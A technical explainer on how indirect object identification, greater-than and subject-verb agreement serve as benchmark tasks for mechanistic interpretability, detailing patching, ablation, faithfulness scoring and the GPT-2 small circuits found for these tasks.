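# Indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement as test tasks for interpretability methods

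## Circuits, prompt pairs and scores

Indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement are small next-word prediction tasks. Researchers use them to test methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses all three. In indirect object identification, the model receives an unfinished sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and "Mary" is the correct next word. In greater-than, it receives "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit number from 42 to 99 is correct. In subject-verb agreement, it receives "The keys on the cabinet", and the correct next word is a plural verb such as "are" or "have".

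Researchers use these tasks to study how a model gets from the prompt to the answer. Nobody needs a language model to do them, and GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this work, already can. An interpretability method takes a model and a behaviour and returns a list of internal parts that supposedly produce the behaviour. For indirect object identification and greater-than, researchers have traced the mechanism in GPT-2 small by hand, so the list can be checked against this reference circuit. For all three tasks, one can also switch off everything that is not on the list and see whether the behaviour survives. This test requires decisions about what counts as a part, what "off" means and how to score what is left.

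### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average gap of about 3.5 between the two names' logits on indirect object identification. A gap of that size makes the right name e^3.5, or roughly 33, times as probable as the wrong one.

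Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, while an MLP block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every head and MLP block takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it, and the model computes the logits from the final sum.

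Circuit research is possible because a sum is easy to separate into its terms. Apart from a rescaling step, the input to the MLP block in layer 10 is the original token vector plus the outputs of every earlier head and MLP block. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these edges can skip layers. For example, a head in layer 2 has a direct connection to layer 11, even though the code only updates a single sum.

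Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is high for 156 components because each attention head has three separate inputs, and each input counts as a separate destination for edges. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Heads and MLP blocks are the usual units, but one can divide the graph more finely, down to single neurons, or give each head a separate node at each token position, as Wang and colleagues did.

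### Patching one component, or one route

The basic experiment is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and stores the output of every component. In the corrupted run, the experimenter changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John", and records the model's answer. In the patched run, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt again but replaces the output of one component, such as a single head in layer 9, with its stored clean output, and the model recomputes everything downstream.

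If the answer moves back towards "Mary", that head carries information that helps separate the two names. Repeating the patched run for every head shows which heads carry such information. To make the effects comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the patched run's improvement over the corrupted run by the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything.

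The experiment can also be run in the other direction, by patching corrupted values into a clean run to see what breaks. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply their part. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no damage because B still supplies what C needs. Real models contain both arrangements. Some heads in GPT-2 small take over a task only after the heads that normally do it have been knocked out, so removing an important component can have little effect.

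Ordinary patching also can't separate a component's direct effect from its effect through later components. Changing the output of MLP 10 changes the input of everything in layer 11, so a drop in the score might come from MLP 10 itself or from a later component that depends on it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to chosen routes. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) send the logits MLP 10's output from a corrupted prompt, whose start year ends in 01, while layer 11 still receives the original output. If the answer changes, MLP 10 acts on the logits directly. To find out what the attention heads in layer 10 contribute through MLP 10, they patch two routes at once, because MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11.

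Wang and colleagues' version of the procedure takes four passes through the model. The first two record activations on the original prompt and the replacement prompt. The third gives the sending head its value from the replacement prompt, freezes all other heads at their original values, recomputes the MLP blocks in between, and records the resulting input to the receiving component. The fourth runs the original prompt with only that input changed, and the experimenter measures the effect on the answer.

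*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to any set of routes from input to output by giving each route its own copy of the input. This is the most precise test available, but the number of complete routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. The test is therefore often impractical, so much of the later work tests only single edges.

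### Three ways to switch a component off

Removing a component's contribution is called ablation. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, and they must replace each missing output in the sum with another value.

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, and got noisy results. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a fixed offset, so removing it can disrupt behavior unrelated to the task. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of reference prompts. A third option, resample ablation, uses the component's output on one other prompt, normally the matched corrupted prompt. This is the same operation as patching corrupted values into a clean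 run.

Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation remove the part of a component's contribution that varies across the reference prompts and keep the part that is constant. If every reference prompt leads up to a name, ablating a head in either way removes its contribution to predicting *which* name comes next but keeps its contribution to predicting that a name comes next, whereas zero ablation would remove both.

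The choice of reference prompts therefore matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Ordinary prompts for the task always repeat one name, so an average over them would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task. The kind of ablation can change a circuit's score considerably, as discussed later.

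### What makes a pair of prompts useful

For Hanna and colleagues, a test task consists of clean prompts, a matched corrupted prompt for each, and a score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that the corrupted prompt does much to define the task, so the sentence template alone is not enough. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

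Patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original prompt reveals those that deal with the language. If both change at once, the experiment can't show which change a given component responds to. A pair should therefore differ only in the information of interest. In the three tasks, the corruption changes only one name, the last two digits of the start year, or the number of the subject ("keys" becomes "key"). The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run lines up with the same position in the other.

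Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the important word in a prompt: scrambling it with random noise and replacing it with an ordinary word. The two methods identified different sets of heads on indirect object identification. With noise, a head that earlier work had found to help with the task appeared, on some measures, to hurt it. They think this happens because noise gives the early layers inputs unlike those the model normally receives, so the experiment measures a malfunction. They call their evidence for this tentative, but matched pairs of ordinary sentences have remained standard. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) still uses corrupted prompts that keep the overall structure and change only the signal relevant to the task.

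A narrow prompt pair cannot show how the model processes what the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss the components that establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, a pair of sentences about Mary and John cannot show how the model comes to expect a name.

### Logit difference and probability difference

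Indirect object identification has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, so the usual score is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(correct token) − logit(chosen wrong token)

For example, if the model gives "Mary" a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 11, the logit difference is 3, and "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John". If some head then adds 2 to the logit of every name, the logits become 16 and 13, but the difference is still 3. The measure is useful because effects that favour all names equally cancel out, leaving only those that bear on the choice between these two. Logits also suit the architecture because each component adds its output to a sum, and so tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the other components have done.

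Logit difference can mislead, though, because it rises by the same amount whether the correct answer's logit goes up or the wrong one's goes down. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that does indiscriminate damage will lower it and look like a partial success. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the answers individually, although they still trust logit difference most when several measures disagree.

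Greater-than and subject-verb agreement use probability difference instead. For greater-than, with a start year whose last two digits are YY and with p(y) the probability of the two-digit ending y, Hanna, Liu and Variengien define it as

probability difference = Σ p(y) for all y > YY − Σ p(y) for all y ≤ YY

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the start year is 1741. The model assigns a total probability of 0.85 to the endings 42 to 99, 0.07 to the endings 00 to 41, and 0.08 to tokens that are not two-digit numbers. The probability difference is 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1. For subject-verb agreement, the probability difference is the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total probability of verbs that do not.

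The switch to probabilities is necessary because these tasks have many correct answers. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that logits are not normalised, so their difference only works with one correct and one incorrect answer. The 1741 example has 58 correct endings and 42 wrong ones. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but raises the sum of the correct logits minus the sum of the wrong ones by 16. Averaging the logits in each group would fix this problem, but an ending with almost no probability would then count as much as the most probable one. Probabilities share a common scale, so one can add them up.

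Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so the same contribution to a logit can have a large or tiny effect on probability, depending on the model's existing logits. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. Tigges and colleagues say they generally prefer logits and use probabilities on these two tasks only because the answers require it.

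### Normalised faithfulness

A logit difference of 3 and a probability difference of 0.78 are on different scales, and neither measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit accounts for, which is what faithfulness is intended to measure.

To score a circuit, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov run the model on a clean prompt but let every edge outside the circuit carry the value from the corrupted prompt. Each component then receives a mixture: current values from the edges inside the circuit, and corrupted values from all the others. If the circuit contains every edge, this is an ordinary clean run. If it contains none, it amounts to a corrupted run. A real circuit falls somewhere in between, usually with the vast majority of the model corrupted. They then compute

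faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on the clean prompts and b′ is the full model's score on the corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run.

In an invented greater-than example, the full model scores 0.8 on clean prompts and −0.4 on corrupted ones. The corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01, but an ending still counts as correct only if it is above the original year's. The gap between the two scores is 1.2. A circuit that scores 0.68 is 1.08 above the corrupted score, so its faithfulness is 1.08/1.2 = 0.9.

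Faithfulness can be below 0 or above 1. If the circuit scores 0.92, its faithfulness is 1.1, so it does better at the task than the full model. This happens when the circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small. If the circuit scores −0.52, its faithfulness is −0.1, so it does worse than a fully corrupted model. This can happen when the circuit keeps such components but leaves out the ones that outweigh them.

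Probability difference cannot exceed 1, so faithfulness in this example cannot exceed about 1.17. Logit difference has no such limit, and some published faithfulness values are far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a model with 70 million parameters, and 0.07 for another in a larger model. A value as high as 3.48 is a poor result, because the circuit behaves very differently from the model it is meant to explain.

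Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals, finding the components that improve performance and finding all the components that affect it in either direction. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each goal. Both start from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, from 0 to 1. The first measure is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and 0 is best.

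*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a community competition built on the benchmark. It lists an area under the curve of 2.30 for one method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which means that the method's circuits had a faithfulness of more than 2 when averaged over sizes. These circuits could not do well on the other measure, because a curve that averages 2.30 must be at least 1.30 away from 1 on average.

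A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how the prompts were corrupted, because the corrupted prompts supply the replacement values and also determine b′. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on indirect object identification, and a useless circuit favors neither name, so that m is 0. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov corrupt the prompts by changing the repeated name to a third one, which leaves the two original names about equally likely. This puts b′ near 0, so the useless circuit gets a faithfulness of about 0. Tigges and colleagues instead make the other name the giver, which reverses the right answer. This puts b′ near −3.5, so the same circuit gets about 0.5.

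Faithfulness also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. One can compute the ratio for each prompt and take the mean, or sum the circuit's effects and the model's effects over all prompts and divide once. Suppose the full model's score exceeds the corrupted baseline by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's score exceeds it by 3.6 and 0.4. The per-prompt faithfulness values are 0.9 and 4.0, with a mean of 2.45, whereas dividing the totals gives 4.0 / 4.1, or about 0.98. The whole difference comes from the second prompt, on which the model barely showed the behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats such extreme values as an artefact of the ratio and favours dividing the totals, partly because discovery algorithms also sum or average each edge's importance over all prompts.

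## Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues built the task from sentences with two clauses. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the opening clause introduces two people, and the main clause names one of them again as the giver. The recipient's name, "Mary", is the IO (indirect object), and the two mentions of the giver are S1 and S2 (S for subject). The last word of the prompt, "to", is the END position, where the model predicts the next token.

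"Interpretability in the Wild" builds its prompts from 15 templates, filled at random with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Two of the templates end in speech instead of a gift ("had a long argument, and afterwards John said to"). Each template comes in an ABBA order, with the recipient first ("Mary and John … John"), and a BABA order, with the giver first ("John and Mary … John"). With the ABBA order alone, a model could get every prompt right by copying the first name. There are 100 × 99 ways to choose a recipient and a giver, so 15 templates in two orders give 297,000 prompts before counting the different places and objects.

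All the names, places and objects are one token long, so S2 always falls at the same position in sentences with the same template and name order. This lets an experimenter average a head's output at that position over many sentences.

Researchers chose this task because it uses meaningful natural language and a short algorithm solves it: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The algorithm gives them definite steps to look for inside the model. The task requires no knowledge of giving or receiving, so a model that only counts names will get these prompts right.

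Mueller and colleagues later enlarged the dataset to 43 templates and 166 names. They keep the names and objects in their private test set out of the public data so that a method cannot do well by fitting particular words.

### What each corruption removes

Different ways of corrupting an indirect object prompt test different things. The table applies five of them to the same sentence.

| Change | Prompt | Answer | What changes | What stays |
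|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | | |
| Three unrelated names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | No single answer | Both candidate names, and the repetition | Sentence structure |
| Third name at S2 | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Mary and John about equally likely | The repetition | Both candidate names and their positions |
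| IO at S2 | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name occurs twice | Both names and their positions, and the fact that one repeats |
| Names exchanged throughout | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Which name has which role | The position of the recipient and of the repeated name |
| New names at IO and S1 | When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to | No single answer | Both candidate names, and the repetition | The giver's name at S2 |

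Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names, which they call the ABC distribution, for both path patching and mean ablation. For the ablation, they averaged activations over ABC sentences from a single template. A position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging within a template preserves the position's grammatical role.

Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by putting a third name at S2. The edges outside the circuit can then still carry information about both original names, whereas the ABC averages contain neither. The S2 corruption therefore tests a narrower part of the computation, namely how the model detects the repetition and uses it to choose a name.

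Patching also cannot reveal heads that act at positions before S2, and the reference circuit contains two such heads. Attention only moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so everything the model computes before S2 is identical in the clean and corrupted runs.

The names of these corruptions can be confusing. Mueller and colleagues use "ABC" for the version that replaces only S2. Both versions contain three different names, but a circuit's scores on the two are not comparable.

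Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads are detected. They patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run, one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they put the IO at S2 and scored by logit difference, they detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the giver, but only one of the three heads that copy the recipient's name to the output. When they put new names at IO and S1, they detected all three copying heads and none of the steering heads.

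The second result makes sense because, in the run with Alice and Bob, restoring a steering head can at most redirect attention from one of those names to the other, so it cannot bring "Mary" back. Restoring a copying head adds "Mary" directly to the sum from which the model computes its logits. An experimenter who used only one corruption would miss part of the mechanism.

Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish between two ways of changing the prompt. Putting the IO at S2 changes both the recipient and the position of the recipient's name. Swapping the names throughout changes only the recipient, so comparing the original and swapped prompts cannot reveal components that track position. In GPT-2 small, position matters more than the name.

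### Which answers count as correct

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the IO a higher logit than S on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The mean logit difference was 3.56, but the mean probability of the IO was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the IO about 35 times as probable as S, so if the IO has a probability of 49%, S has about 1.4% and other tokens share the remaining half. For example, "John gave a drink to" could continue with "the" or "his". The logit difference doesn't account for these continuations because it compares only the two names.

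The 99.3% is therefore a score on a two-way choice. Accuracy in the usual sense is stricter, because the IO has to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports both numbers for one test set. GPT-2 small ranked the IO above S on about 99% of the prompts but had an accuracy of about 91%. On about 8% of the prompts, then, it ranked the IO above S but ranked another token above both.

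Mueller and colleagues get a similar accuracy of 92% with greedy generation, which takes the most probable token at each step. Llama-3.1 8B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters, scores only 71% with the same method. Any continuation other than the IO counts as an error, even a reasonable one, so the lower score does not show that Llama confuses the two names.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a still lower accuracy for GPT-2 small, 79.7% on 300 prompts. They let the model generate three tokens greedily, took the first alphanumeric one, and required it to match the IO exactly. This rule is nearly the same as greedy accuracy, so the rule alone cannot explain why their result is about 12 points below that of Mueller and colleagues.

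Most of that difference comes from the phrase "the keys", one of the eight objects in their prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. Without the "the keys" prompts, the accuracy is 236/255, or 92.5%, in line with the other two measurements. Of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%, roughly 7 points come from comparing the IO with every other token, and roughly 13 come from the prompts with "the keys".

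Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested five random draws of the prompts to check that the effect was not due to sampling. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on the keys prompts from 75.0% to 93.3%. To look for the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that are each active on few inputs. One feature responded strongly to the keys prompts, and an automatic labeller had described it as concerning encryption keys. Removing it did not improve accuracy on these prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simpler possible explanation is that "the keys to" is often followed by something that keys open, such as "the house". If so, the model may still rank the IO above S.

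They describe 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the original paper gives no accuracy by this rule. The original circuit explains the logit difference, that is, how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in the prompt.

### The 26 heads

The reference circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero. "S1+1" is the token right after S1 ("went" in the example sentence).

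| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Records which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Steers the name movers away from the giver |
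| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copies the recipient's name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Mostly copies names when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits, but the computation is easier to follow in the order it runs. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream.

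The induction heads detect the same repetition indirectly. At the second "John", they attend to "went" because the token before it was also "John". Earlier research had identified induction heads as heads that continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the logit of B after the next A. Here that would mean predicting "went" again. The circuit instead uses their output as a pointer to S1 and a sign that the name has occurred before.

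At "to", the last token of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" (average attention 0.51) and copy information from that token. This information enters the queries of the name movers, which determine where those heads attend. The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" (average attention 0.59) and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find evidence for each link, taking replacement values from the ABC prompts. They first patched the direct route from every head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four routes at once moved the name movers' attention from the IO towards S1. They repeated the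 procedure for the S-inhibition heads' values, which identified heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, and then for the induction heads' keys, which identified 2.2 and 4.11. The remaining three early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act on the S-inhibition heads' keys and have more diffuse attention patterns.

This establishes which heads affect which, but not what they do. To test the name movers, the authors simulated each head attending only to a single name. That name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The early heads behaved the same way on text unrelated to the task, which consisted of sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other head in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction.

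### A pointer and a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (that of S1). Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the heads' output in a clean run with their output on a specially altered prompt.

Suppose the clean prompt has "Mary and John … John" and the altered one "John and Mary … John". In both, the name to avoid is "John", but in the altered prompt it stands in first place. If the S-inhibition heads passed on only the name, the patch would change nothing. If they passed on only the place, the name movers would now avoid the first name, which in the clean prompt is "Mary", and copy "John". To remove the information about the name and keep the place, the authors replaced both names with random ones in the same order. They measured these logit differences:

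| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position is enough to make the model favour the wrong name, while inverting the name only halves the logit difference. The six values fit a simple sum well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and name is 1 if original, 0 if random and −1 if inverted. Position has more than twice the weight of name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

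The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads with an altered position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, whereas patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%. The signal also seems to encode the distance between S1 and S2 rather than their absolute positions. Patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which shifts both mentions by the same amount, barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57.

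### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to write the recipient's name. The researchers classified eight of these as backup name movers because they belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary.

Four of the backup heads look much like ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to the IO and S1 and copy both names, one favours S1, and one attends to S2 and lowers the logit of that name. After the ablation, both negative heads also do less harm, and 10.7 starts to help. "Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that dropout may have caused this redundancy, but does not test the idea. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favours models that still work when some of their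 parts are missing.

The explanation for the negative name movers is also only a guess. These heads copy names as reliably as the name movers do, but with the opposite sign. A model's training loss is high when it is confident and wrong, so these heads may hedge by lowering the logit of the leading candidate.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for checking the circuit. All three use F, the mean logit difference that remains after mean-ablating some of the heads. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with a further set of heads K removed.

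Their version of faithfulness is a plain difference instead of the normalised ratio that later work adopted, so 0 is the best value:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 0.46 less, which is 87% of the model's score. This percentage holds only for mean ablation over the ABC prompts. It is also an average, so we can't tell from it whether the circuit agrees with the model on individual prompts or makes the same errors.

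Faithfulness cannot detect a missing duplicate. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains one of them is perfectly faithful and misses half of what the model does. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after the same heads are gone from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

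|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

In the imaginary model, let K be the mechanism that the circuit contains. Removing K makes the circuit fail completely, but the model can still perform the task using the duplicate, so the score is large.

With 26 heads there are 2^26 possible sets, about 67 million, and far more if each head at each position is treated separately. "Interpretability in the Wild" tried three ways of choosing K. Random sets and sets consisting of one whole class gave low incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the score, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. For some sets of heads, the circuit and the model therefore respond very differently to the same removal, so the circuit must lack something the model can use. These sets mix heads from several classes (one contains 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and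 2.2), and the paper found no interpretation for them.

Minimality guards against the opposite error of including heads that do nothing. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is necessary because of the redundancy. Removing one S-inhibition head may do little while the other three are present. With the other three gone, removing head 7.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head in the circuit changes the score by at least 1% of the full model's value for some K, though a few barely reach that threshold. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change is from 0.45 to 0.41.

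A naive circuit of 13 heads, built for comparison, contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, but no backup or negative name movers. Its score is within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's score differs by 0.46.

The naive circuit probably scores so well because its omissions cancel out. It lacks several heads that help with the task, but also the two negative name movers, and removing those two from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07. In the completeness tests, removing random sets or whole classes of heads lowered the naive circuit's score much more than the model's, while the full circuit stayed close to the model. However, the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits. The evidence therefore supports the 26 heads as a better account than the 13, but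 not as a complete one.

### When both names occur twice

If GPT-2 small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is still "Mary".

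The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked S above the IO rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The control prompts had an added sentence about John instead, so S occurred three times and the IO once. The model ranked S higher on only 0.4% of these prompts, so adding a sentence does not in itself worsen the model's performance.

This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. However, the model still ranked "Mary" higher on more than three quarters of the altered prompts, although an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have had no names left to choose from. GPT-2 small must also use some other information, which cannot be identified from the circuit. The authors observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2 on these prompts, which never happens on the prompts they used to find the circuit.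 They concede that someone could have thought of such a simple trick without knowing the circuit. Later work with other prompt variants examines whether the model uses one circuit for all of them.

### Parts without an explanation

The circuit lists only attention heads, because only they move information between positions. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running when they tested it, so the 87% is the result for the 26 heads together with all 12 MLP blocks. Ablating the first-layer block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single block has little effect, but ablating the other eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what the blocks contribute.

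The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. They traced what these heads read there and what they write at END, but found no earlier head with a significant direct effect on these heads' queries. The three diffuse early heads act on the keys and may strengthen the signal at S2, but this is at most part of the explanation. For lack of time, the researchers did not check in the model's weights that the duplicate token heads compare tokens and copy positions, and they did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

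## Greater-than

The reference circuit for indirect object identification consists of attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, whereas in greater-than the MLP blocks perform most of the computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien built the task from a single template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX stands for the first two digits of the start year and YY for the last two. A two-digit completion is correct if it is greater than YY.

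They drew XX from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98, which gives 7 × 97 = 679 start years. The 120 nouns name things that can last for some time, such as "siege", "pilgrimage" and "unemployment", and come from FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. The list includes "warfare" but not "war", the usual example in the literature. Combining the nouns and start years gives 81,480 possible prompts, of which the main measurements use a random 10,000. The paper also mentions 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899, which does not fit these limits. Only the noun and the digits change, so each token position has the same role in every prompt.

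### How the tokeniser limits the years

GPT-2's tokeniser represents frequent strings as single tokens, including multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century. Rarer years such as 1741 consist of two tokens, "17" and "41". In ordinary text, "17" is never followed by a separate "00", because "1700" is one token, so GPT-2 could not have learned to predict "00" there. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one correct and one incorrect ending that could have followed the century's token in GPT-2's training data. For example, the only correct ending for 1798 is 99, and the only incorrect endings for 1702 that meet this condition are 01 and 02.

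Other models split numbers differently. Singh and Strouse (2024) report in *Tokenization counts* that LLaMA and PaLM use one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have separate tokens for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B also split numbers into single digits, and Llama-3-8B mostly uses three-digit tokens.

In a model with single-digit tokens, the token after "17" is only the tens digit of the answer. If the start year is 1741, the digits 5 to 9 lead to a correct year and 0 to 3 to a wrong one. But 4 could lead to either 1740, which is wrong, or 1749, which is correct, so one prediction is not enough to score the answer.

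Three-digit tokens cause a different problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 100% for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B. Llama splits a year such as 1741 into "174" and "1", so the token "17" followed by another two-digit token presumably never appeared in its training data, and it predicts white space instead. The 0% results from the prompt format, so it is not evidence that Llama cannot compare years.

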